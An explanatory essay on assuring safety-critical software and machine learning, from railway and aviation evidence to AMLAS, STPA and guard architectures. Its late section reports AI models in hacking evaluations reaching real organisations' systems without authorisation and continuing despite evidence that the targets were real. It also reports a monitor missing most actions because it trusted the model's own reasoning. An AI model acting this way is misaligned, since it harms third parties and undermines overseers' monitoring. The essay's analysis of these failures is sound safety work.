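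Railways offer one of the few attempts to check the top level against experience. Short, in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated how long SIL 4 signalling equipment had been running, using public figures for equipment on trains and for four makes of interlocking, the systems that keep signals from sending trains into each other's path. The total was 710 million hours, with no reported accidents. Short conservatively counted this as one accident, which gives about 1.4 per billion hours. (The 3/t formula gives a ceiling of about 4.2, because Short's shortcut corresponds to only 63% confidence.)

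But SIL bands refer to dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident. In Britain, there had been about 500 potentially dangerous cases of trains passing red signals for every resulting accident. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling failures, between 100 and 1,000 to one. This put the rate of dangerous failures at one per 1 million to 10 million hours, which is the band for SIL 2. Short thought that counting the equipment missing from the data might bring the rate to the edge of the SIL 4 band, but called this a conjecture.

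Because the calculation starts from an accident that never happened, it cannot show that SIL 4 equipment falls short. It also includes no equipment built to lower levels, so it cannot show whether the extra rigour made a difference. Comparing SIL 1 and SIL 2 products would be more informative, since their failures should be frequent enough to count. Applying the result to SIL 4 would still require extrapolation, as Butler and Finelli warned about all such comparisons.

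### Aviation's good record

Defenders of process standards reply that aircraft software has worked. When Daniels and Tudor wrote, there were 27,012 commercial jets in service. In nearly 30 years, no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

This is impressive product evidence, but nobody had it when regulators approved the first of those aircraft. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log about 81 million hours annually and would need 37 years without a failure to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. Even that estimate would be generous, because it pools aircraft that run many different programs. As with signalling, a count of accidents also misses failures from which the crew recovered.

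The record also provides little evidence about whether the requirements were right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements had it push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor discuss these accidents and call requirements the weak link. By their account, the software process succeeded even in the aircraft that crashed. That is consistent with DO-178C's narrow purpose, but it makes the record weaker evidence for safety as a whole.

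C. Michael Holloway of NASA has tried to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. His paper *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* began with the guidance's assumptions and its claims about test coverage, and the US Federal Aviation Administration later published a full report, Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018). The basic argument is that if the requirements given to the software team are right, and the team preserves them at each step down to the code, the software will do what the aircraft needs. In the 737 MAX, those requirements were wrong. Writing out the argument lets people see and challenge such conditions, though it doesn't make them true.

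A good record is especially weak evidence for any single practice. Compliance with the standard has been the main route to approval for airliner software, so there is no large group of airliners for comparison whose developers worked differently. The practices are also used together, alongside backup systems, cautious changes to proven designs and trained pilots, so the record cannot separate their effects as a controlled trial could. If one of the 71 objectives contributed nothing, the record would look the same.

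Regulators do not rely on process alone either. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator EASA told a meeting it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. They dispute EASA's preference for separately written software, but if manufacturers add any second protection, the safety record will be partly due to that protection as well as to the process.

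In slides for a 2016 workshop, the computer scientist John Rushby wrote, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". He was concerned that if engineers do not know which parts of the process mattered, they cannot predict what will happen when aircraft become more autonomous or developers adopt new methods.

### Adding test results to prior confidence

The 3/t formula leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets them include it by starting with a probability based on earlier evidence, called a prior, and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed how much the conclusion depends on the prior. An observer who starts in almost complete ignorance and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. Someone who wants even odds that it will last a million hours, but will test it for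 only a thousand, must have almost that much confidence before the test begins.

Process is one possible reason to believe that software is safe. Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice is best understood as evidence that software has no faults, because engineers use reviews and proofs to remove faults or show that none exist, rather than to achieve a particular failure rate.

Suppose a careful process justifies 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous faults, and that a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 hours on average. A faulty program has a 5% chance of running for 30,000 hours without failing. If the program passes that test, the probability that it has no dangerous faults rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.4%. Running ten copies at once, the test would take about four months.

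Now suppose a faulty version would fail only once in 10 million hours. It would almost certainly pass the same test, so passing leaves confidence at about 90%. Testing can remove most of the doubt about frequent failures, but engineers still have to rely on the process for confidence that there are no rare ones.

The 90% is therefore important, but hard to justify. If all we know about a development method is that it succeeded on all of n earlier projects, the standard Bayesian estimate that it will succeed next time is (n+1)/(n+2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, but reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes without a failure. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and "success" here means a failure rate so low that confirming it takes a very long time in service. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining process and test evidence helps, but not enough to reach the most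 demanding targets.

Engineers often fill the gap with expert judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to turn an expert's stated confidence into a cautious claim. An expert might be 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, then in the worst case the system would fail every time. The probability of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as about one in 100, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong.

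For self-driving cars, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends asking how much road testing adds to what developers could already claim. This is more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's calculation, because nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions. But someone still has to show how much confidence those precautions justify.

Process evidence is also used, less ambitiously, to show that people can trust test results, as with the emergency brake's test images. Habli and colleagues accept it in this role, but want developers to add an explicit argument linking the test results and other evidence to each safety function. McDermid had also favoured product evidence, but concluded that neither product nor process evidence could readily show that developers had reduced the risks from software as far as was reasonably practicable.

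## How is a machine-learning component assured over its whole lifecycle?

Software safety standards assume that people write down what a program must do and then write code that does it. An automatic brake's neural network instead learns from labelled images. Training adjusts its millions of internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Engineers who want process evidence for such a network therefore have to begin with the images and keep collecting evidence after the car is on the road.

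### Why the older standards do not fit

Vidot and colleagues point out a problem with applying aviation's DO-178C to neural networks, which is that nobody can trace a network's learned numbers to particular requirements. Measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code doesn't help either, because a typical image network performs the same arithmetic on every picture. A test with one photograph therefore exercises all of the network's code without showing how it handles people in dark coats.

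The network's behaviour comes from its data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, warns that if the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong. No requirements document will show the omission. The report also notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

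The older methods still apply to the computer that runs the network, where a memory fault is as dangerous as ever. But Burton argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that these methods are poorly suited to finding insufficiencies, his term for weaknesses in a network that is running exactly as its developers trained it.

The world outside the car also changes. An automatic brake trained on images collected before electric scooters were common will meet scooter riders, whose outlines it has rarely seen. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), which is about driverless trains, gives three reasons to retrain a model after release: operators notice anomalies, the surroundings change, or a new law adds compulsory tests. Railway companies traditionally update safety-critical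 software only every few months or years, because reassessing it takes so long. A model that keeps learning in use is harder still to assure, since ISO/IEC point out that its behaviour drifts away from what the engineers tested.

### The emergency brake in six stages

The University of York's method for such components is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. SMIRK's developers used it for their simulated brake. It runs alongside development, and each of its six stages ends with a piece of written argument. Together, the pieces form the safety case for the component. For an emergency brake, the evidence and claims might look like this:

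| Stage | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the car, its roads and the network's role | The network does its share of controlling the hazards on these roads |
| Safety requirements | Expert reviews; simulations | The numerical requirements capture what the brake needs |
| Data management | Data requirements; a log of how the team made the data; checks on the result | The images are good enough to train and test the network |
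| Model learning | A log of design choices; developers' own test results | The team chose and trained the network soundly |
| Verification | Results on images the developers never saw | The network meets each requirement on new images |
| Deployment | Tests in the car; a list of expected errors and responses to them | The brake stays safe when the network is wrong |

Scoping starts from the brake's two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and determines how much of the risk the network must control. Hawkins and colleagues give a sample requirement for a self-driving car: at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. They leave neural networks out of the requirement because it has to apply whatever technology the team picks.

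The team needs to justify the detection distance, which it can do with a calculation. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and if it brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) it also needs about 14 metres to stop. Spotting someone at 50 metres therefore leaves 36 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to decide whether to brake. At SMIRK's ten images a second, that is 26 images. The team can set a less demanding requirement for the network if a radar can detect the same person independently. An attentive driver also helps, although people who trust automation tend to watch less closely. AMLAS assumes that the network's requirement is correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole car. Aviation's software process relied on the same assumption in the 737 MAX.

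"Identify pedestrians" is too vague to test a network against, so the team has to turn it into numerical requirements. For example, it could use SMIRK's figure and require the network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres by day, at dusk or at night under headlights. One of the AMLAS examples similarly requires "an accuracy of at least 0.93", but accuracy can be misleading here. If one image in twenty contains a person, a detector that never reports anyone classifies 95% of the images correctly. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and also want requirements for robustness, such as recognising people whatever their pose. The team can check the numbers by asking experts to review them, or by simulating a detector that misses exactly 7% of pedestrians and seeing whether the simulated car stops in time.

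The next step is to set four kinds of requirements for the data. Relevance means the images resemble what the car's camera will see, which rules out aerial photographs. Completeness means they cover the conditions in which the car will drive. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, and balance concerns the proportions of different people and conditions. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its training records were 93.6% male, though doctors would use it for women as well.

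The number of combinations a complete dataset must cover grows quickly. For a network that reads road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Photographing them all is impractical, so the team has to list the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. It also divides the images into three sets, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one that the developers never see. Unlike the people who gather the other two sets, those who gather the hidden set are trying to make the network fail.

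Training usually produces several candidate networks, and the developers record why they chose one. When a network fails a test, they have no line of code to correct. In one AMLAS example, they look through the images the network got wrong, notice that many show bright sunlight, and collect more images taken in those conditions. They also choose how confident the network must be before it reports a person. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more braking when no one is there.

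To verify the chosen network, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test it on the hidden images. Suppose they show it 1,000 pedestrians and it misses 50. That is 5%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of a little over 6%, so the network seems to meet its 7% limit. But if 20 of those pedestrians wore dark clothes at night and the network missed eight of them, its miss rate for that group is 40%. The overall figure would not reveal this, and even separate figures for day, dusk and night might not. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the results to cover combinations of conditions. Mathematical proof is a limited alternative to testing. An engineer can prove that a network's answer will stay the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but this gives little assurance about how the network will perform in rain.

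In the last stage, engineers put the network in the car and plan for its mistakes. One suggestion in AMLAS is to take the majority result over several consecutive images. If the network misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses are independent, a vote over five images fails only about 0.3% of the time. But a network that cannot detect people in dark coats will miss the same person in all five. If every miss is of that kind, voting doesn't help, and the car still misses 7% of pedestrians. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs also did not fail independently.

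A self-driving car also has to check that the assumptions behind its safety case hold. If the developers assumed daylight, for instance, the car can use a light sensor to detect dusk and hand control back to the driver. Before release, the team can run the network in "shadow" mode, recording what it would have done while another system controls the car.

AMLAS requires monitoring in operation, but Hawkins and colleagues mostly refer readers to other guidance for the argument that the component stays safe over years of use. Zeller and colleagues go further with a railway process in which trains in service collect data on unfamiliar situations, developers use the data to retrain the model, and an independent assessor reviews the updated safety case before the new version carries passengers. They acknowledge that much of this is hard to automate. Frequent updates also make it harder to accumulate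 evidence, because the miles one version drove are less informative about the next.

### When cleaning data is safety work

Suppose a contractor spends two weeks correcting the labels on photographs of pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. This is safety work, though it looks like ordinary data quality work, because it helps prevent the network from failing to detect a pedestrian. To control that hazard, the network must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. A label on a half-hidden person must therefore mark the part of the body closest to the roadway. Hawkins and colleagues give this labelling rule as an example, and the old labels don't follow it.

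The team can use the chain to decide which photographs to fix first and how exact the labels must be. The chain also implies that these fixes should reduce the network's errors with half-hidden people, and the verification team can check whether they do.

Now suppose the contractor corrects the same labels because the company wants a better score on a public image-recognition benchmark. The labeled photographs end up just as good, but the company had no particular reason to fix the labels on half-hidden pedestrians before those on half-hidden bicycles, and it has no way to tell when the labels are good enough for the brake. If safety work is work whose main purpose is to manage safety, only the first round of corrections counts, even though the second may have prevented as many injuries.

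Better labels can lower a model's measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three retinal specialists first labelled eye scans by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels than against the majority-vote labels. But fewer errors overall do not necessarily mean fewer dangerous ones. AMLAS makes this distinction by counting interpretability, security and usability as safety requirements only where they affect the outputs that could contribute to a hazard.

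A team could write the chain of reasons afterwards, for work it had done anyway. To check for this, an assessor can ask whether the hazard changed anything about the work, such as the choice of photographs or the contractor's stopping point.

### Burton's four kinds of evidence

AMLAS specifies what evidence a team should produce but gives much less guidance on how strong it has to be. Burton finds the same weakness across the safety field, whose processes and argument structures lack detailed criteria for evidence. Machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, improve one measure at a time without making clear whether the resulting system will be acceptably safe.

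Burton's remedy is to trace how a network causes an accident. Suppose the training images include few people at dusk. This is a cause, and the resulting insufficiency is that the network detects low-contrast figures poorly. A man in a grey coat crossing at dusk is a triggering condition. If the network doesn't report him, that is an error, and it becomes a failure if nothing else in the system compensates for it. Engineers can intervene at several points in this sequence, and Burton sorts the evidence by those points.

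The most direct kind is a measured failure rate. The team states its assumptions about the conditions of use and the guarantees the system must give, and then asks whether

P(guarantees met | assumptions hold) ≥ the acceptance criterion.

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability depends on how often each situation arises. If a network misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, its overall miss rate is 11% when half the encounters are at night and 3.8% when a tenth are. Nobody knows the true mix for all the roads a car will use, so Burton regards every such measurement as an approximation.

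Evidence about the network's weaknesses makes the approximation more trustworthy. Testers can examine whether errors are scattered or come in runs, search for conditions that trigger them, and measure how much image noise the network tolerates. They can also look inside the network to see which parts of an image influenced it, though Burton notes that this may not measure anything that leads to errors.

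A third kind of evidence concerns protection while the car is driving, which Burton measures by the proportion of errors it catches. If the network misses 7% of pedestrians and a comparison with radar catches nine in ten of those misses, 0.7% of pedestrians are still missed. Burton observes that false alarms are often easier to filter out than misses, so developers can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed pedestrians. In a braking system, this trade-off depends on how well the filter works, because any false alarm that gets through causes ghost braking.

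The remaining kind covers changes to the design, such as adding dusk images, choosing another type of network or keeping the car off certain roads. Burton requires the team to show that a change worked, using the failure rate and the tests for weaknesses.

Even with all four, a "leap of faith" remains between the evidence and the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Burton wants to make it as small as possible, and expects that for many applications no convincing argument will exist unless developers narrow what the system has to do. His framework also leaves each team to find its own thresholds, which is the hardest part. The 7% limit for the brake's network is easy to test, but the acceptable rate of fatal failures for the whole brake is far lower, so testing for it would again take impossibly long.

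### What the standards cover

TR 5469 is the most general of the documents on this subject. It describes three ways AI can relate to a safety function, and the brake can illustrate each. The network that looks for pedestrians is AI inside the safety function. Conventional software that limits how hard an AI-controlled car may brake on a motorway is a non-AI function that guards against AI. A program that uses AI to help engineers write the brake's software is AI in the development of a safety function, and is not installed in the car. The distinction matters for assurance because, in the motorway case, engineers can apply the established standards to the conventional software and rely less on evidence about the network.

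The other documents are more specialised, and they differ in how much they tell developers to do:

- ISO/PAS 8800 is for road vehicles. In its draft, ISO explained how to apply ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard on malfunctions, to AI systems, and how work on the AI should connect with safety work on the whole vehicle.
- UL 4600 is for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. According to Zeller and colleagues, it lists the topics that a safety case must address but recommends no particular methods and defines no separate stages for machine learning.
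- The European aviation regulator, EASA, set out "learning assurance" in a 2021 concept paper. Its aim is to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Zeller and colleagues criticise it for not explaining how this fits into the rest of aircraft development.

EASA's approach is the closest to DO-178C because it also bases confidence on a disciplined process. UL 4600 lets developers choose their methods, which suits a technology that changes every year, but assessors then have to judge each company's argument on its merits. Under both approaches, it is still difficult to infer a failure rate from a well-run process.

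Some engineers want the standards themselves to set numerical limits. In September 2026, China's standards administration approved a project for an international standard on AI safety in cars, which Chinese and American experts lead jointly. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, criticizes existing standards for offering only general principles. In the report, Li Bo, a researcher at the Chinese automotive standards institute, gives a maximum of one incident per 10,000 hours of autonomous driving and wants to divide that allowance among the car's AI subsystems.

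By the 3/t formula, 30,000 hours without an incident would support that figure, and a hundred cars could drive those hours in under two weeks. Because the test is so easy, it matters what counts as an incident. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles. If every incident killed someone, cars at the limit would be over 300 times as deadly per mile as American drivers. The term must therefore include much milder events, and deaths would need a separate, far stricter limit.

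ISO and IEC are also writing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469. The new document will contain requirements, whereas a technical report only informs. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, part 1 contains the requirements, and developers are meant to use it with existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment, when voting and comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026.

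### How far does a lifecycle reach?

All these approaches cover only what affects the system's behaviour. Labels count if bad ones could make the brake miss a pedestrian, and the pay of the person who drew them counts only if it affects the labels.

*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources published by the British engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, goes much further. It argues that safe adoption of AI depends on its safe creation as well as its safe use, starting with the minerals in the hardware. Lithium mining in Chile's Puna de Atacama has exposed people downstream to chemicals, and the search for minerals elsewhere destroys habitats and pollutes water. The review also covers the workers who label data, including those who draw boxes around pedestrians for self-driving cars. Some labellers in Kenya earn as little as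 $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours, without formal contracts.

Coldicutt and colleagues widen safety by extending the boundary of the system to include people who never see the car. Bringing discrimination and emotional distress under the word "safety" added new kinds of harm, whereas poisoned water is harm in the oldest engineering sense. They are right that a single total of benefits and harms would hide who benefits and who is harmed. A brake could save lives in Munich while harming people's health in Chile, and still look like an improvement overall.

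A brake engineer might reply that this has always been true. Steel mills injure people too, but nobody puts a mill's accident record in the safety case for a brake disc. Labour and environmental law cover the mill, and the inspectors who enforce it know more about furnaces than the carmaker does. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, a summary of the review, Coldicutt argues that AI supply chains are opaque, so the companies that buy AI often lack the information to assess such harms, and that none of the regulatory frameworks in the review fully covers them. This is a good argument for making someone responsible for the harms, but a weaker one for addressing them in the safety case, because the brake's engineers have no authority over a lithium mine and no expertise in running one.

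The narrow and wide views could agree about labelling. Coldicutt and colleagues hold that early steps such as labelling affect how reliable the finished system is. If so, exhausted workers are a cause of missed pedestrians, and their hours belong in the data log under AMLAS's own rule. A carmaker could test this by comparing the error rates of boxes drawn in the first and twelfth hours of a shift. If the boxes were equally accurate, the narrow view would give it no reason to shorten the shift.

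## When is systems engineering for AI also safety work?

A carmaker could follow AMLAS at every stage and still sell a dangerous car, because AMLAS covers only the neural network and takes the network's requirement as given. The remaining work is systems engineering, which covers the whole car, its driver and its surroundings from first design to disposal. Much of this work is record-keeping and agreements between teams, which makers of harmless products also do.

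Suppose the supplier of the automatic brake's camera reduces its rate after dark from ten images a second to five, because longer exposures make clearer images. The network then recognises people better at night. But to avoid ghost braking, the brake acts only after the network has found the same person in three further images. That used to take 0.3 seconds and now takes 0.6, so at 50 km/h the car travels about 4 metres further before it starts to brake.

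Several ordinary practices could catch this. Systems engineers write requirements for the whole brake, including how quickly it must respond. They define interfaces, so the camera's maker has to promise a minimum number of images per second. Configuration control means keeping an exact record of which camera, software and trained network each car contains, and keeping untested combinations off the road. Change management means working out what else a change would affect before altering a part, and repeating the relevant tests. Once the car is in use, monitoring can detect that images are arriving too slowly, and a fallback can respond, for example by warning the driver and limiting the car's speed.

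Requirements are harder to write for a network that learns from examples. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) discusses a partial solution, which is to limit what the system can do and show that anything the network might learn within those limits is safe. For example, a delivery robot that cannot exceed walking pace is unlikely to run anyone over fatally, whatever its network has learned, but it could still block a fire exit. Kroll and Berzins warn that claims that a system is safe within its limits rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

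### Accidents without a broken part

In the camera example, the camera, the network and the brake all meet their specifications, yet the car is more dangerous than before. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around cases like this. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts her method to AI that learns by trial and error, she attributes accidents to inadequate control instead of chains of component failures. Control here includes a brake controller slowing a car, a manager refusing to release an update, and a regulator ordering a recall.

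A sceptic could point out that some part is always at fault, since the brake's specification should have mentioned the image rate. But only someone who looked at the camera and the brake together would have known to include it, so Leveson's claim is most useful as advice to look at parts together.

Her method for looking is called STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Applied to the brake, it might go like this:

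| Step | Question | Automatic brake |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Which outcomes are unacceptable? | A pedestrian or someone in a car is killed or hurt |
| Hazards | Which states of the system would lead to a loss in the worst conditions? | The car is too close to a pedestrian to stop; the car slows sharply for no reason |
| Control structure | Who or what controls what, and what feedback do they get? | The driver and the brake controller operate the brakes; the network reports what is ahead; the carmaker sends updates and receives fault reports |
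| Unsafe control actions | When would giving a command, or not giving it, cause a hazard? | The controller brakes too late |
| Loss scenarios | Why would that happen? | The controller's timing assumes ten images a second, and the camera sends five |

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must not slow sharply without a reason". They then consider four ways each command in the control structure could be unsafe. The controller might not brake at all, brake for a drifting plastic bag with a lorry close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes before the car has stopped. They analyse the carmaker's command to install an update in the same way. It would be unsafe, for instance, to send software written for the new camera to cars that still have the old one.

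The last step produces requirements. Here, the camera must send at least ten images a second, and the car must react if it doesn't. STPA identifies hazards and their causes by considering the worst case. It doesn't estimate how often that case will occur, so measuring the risk requires other methods.

### STPA on frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what STPA could add, Mylius tried it on an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, for confidential research. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and it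 might leak the company's secrets.

Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, and traced one hazard to its causes. One relevant command is the order to shut the agent down. The responsible team might fail to give that order, give it without cause, give it too late or keep the agent off for too long. Mylius then asked why a team might give the order late. In one scenario, the software alerts the team to an attempted leak, but the team lets the agent continue under closer watch because there is pressure to finish urgent research and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

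Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, including human and organisational ones. The example shows that STPA can find such causes, but not that it finds more than another method would, because nobody ran another method on the same case. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. The case came from a published sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be complete, so adding to it was easy. No developer supplied details of a real system, so some of the scenarios may be impossible in practice and some real ones may be missing.

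The best evidence of practical value that Mylius cites is a Google pilot study on keeping online services running. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have led to at least four major incidents being prevented. That is a good result for a small effort, though it depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the defects had been caught earlier. Mylius proposes a similar pilot at an AI company, in which one or two people would analyse a real system and compare their results and costs with those of the existing process.

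Later work has produced more specific constraints. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from the hazard that a model's safeguards no longer match its abilities. From this it derives the constraint that the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the labour STPA requires, not the method's value, as the main constraint on wider use. Language models could do some of the work, but the same paper applies STPA to a tool that uses them this way and finds hazards in the tool. For example, a call to the model may go unlogged, or two parts of one analysis may come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. These failures of configuration control could cause the analysis of an otherwise sound brake to miss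 a hazard.

### Protecting a system from its own AI

In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee observed that machine learning usually assumes the data has already been collected, whereas safety engineering requires specifying what data to collect. Much machine-learning research also assumes that conditions will stay the same, and judges models only by their accuracy. The committee concluded that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both fields.

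One of its proposals is for public datasets that divide a task into scenarios, with a rating of how severe the harm could be in each. Suppose two networks are each tested on 900 pedestrians in slow traffic and 100 in fast traffic. The first misses 9 in slow traffic and 10 in fast, and the second misses 27 and 2. The first is more accurate, with 19 misses against 29, so a team that chose by accuracy would pick it. But if a collision in fast traffic is ten times as harmful as one in slow traffic, the first network is more dangerous, with a harm score of 9 + 100 = 109 against 27 + 20 = 47 for the second.

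Mathematical verification won't provide meaningful guarantees about large language models soon. The committee found that existing methods could handle only neural networks orders of magnitude smaller than the best image-recognition models, and that scaling them up to large language models was not feasible.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component whose failure would be critical, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore treat the AI as untrusted and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its outputs and can overrule it. Some organisations already work this way. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a leader of AI services on a national government's main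 citizen platform describes designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model can't be trusted.

An emergency brake can act as a guard on a self-driving car by stopping it when the main software would hit someone. But the brake also has to recognise people, which usually takes another neural network, and if both networks learned from similar images, they may both miss a man in a dark coat. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need AI to perceive the world, and recommend making them different from the systems they check. A human supervisor would be different, but Kroll and Berzins note that people who oversee automation are often ineffective because they get tired of alarms, lose track of the machine's mode, or lose skills they no longer practise.

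In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge developers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to engineer systems that use AI safely. They consider alignment, making a model behave as its developers intend, intractable for opaque models. This is a much stronger claim than saying that guards are useful, and a set of accidents in 2026 is relevant to it.

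### The security tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests new models' hacking ability with exercises against made-up targets. Some of these exercises ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, over seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

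Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that neither company knew about the open connection and attributes it to a misunderstanding between them. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was starting a test while the environment was connected to the internet. The cause was a false assumption, which no feedback corrected. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

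Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another problem, which change management could address. Its engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. People register new domains all the time, so a name that is harmless when engineers write a test may not be harmless later. Irregular now wants to recheck its tests before each run and to document every test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The incidents were hard to spot afterwards because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and because the records of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity.

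Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the runs as they happen. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may be wrong.

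Here, the dull work of checking a network setting was safety work in a fairly strict sense. The hazard was that a model skilled at hacking, with some safeguards deliberately switched off for the test, could reach real systems. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

Anthropic also faulted the models. In July it had judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had put too much weight on those statements. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this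 biased reasoning and recklessness. Another model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Isolation would not have prevented this, and configuration control would not have caught an error, because the testers intended the configuration.

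Monitoring had mixed results. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring models would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on the untrusted model's explanations is not very independent of that model. Newer monitors, built specifically to catch attempts to leave a test environment, detected the behaviour reliably.

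These incidents support Bloomfield and Rushby's priorities more than their advice to give up on alignment. Isolation was the simplest fix and would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But an agent that needs the internet for its work can't be isolated from it, and its guards will sometimes fail. When they do, a model that stops when it detects that it is attacking a real company causes less harm than one that dismisses the evidence and continues.

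### If good engineering is safety work, what isn't?

Even if checking a network setting can be safety work, the term "safety work" is useful only if it excludes some good engineering. Payroll software also benefits from clear requirements, version records and tested updates. If all such work counted, a company could report a larger safety budget by relabelling its ordinary software work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that dependability engineers traditionally treat safety as only one part of dependability, while people in AI use "safety" for the whole.

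The usual reply is that work counts as safety work only if it is linked to a hazard, as with the corrected labels. Controlling the camera's image rate then counts, but changing the colours of the dashboard menu doesn't, even if both go through the same forms and approval meeting, unless the colours could, say, hide a warning. This view suits engineers who regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

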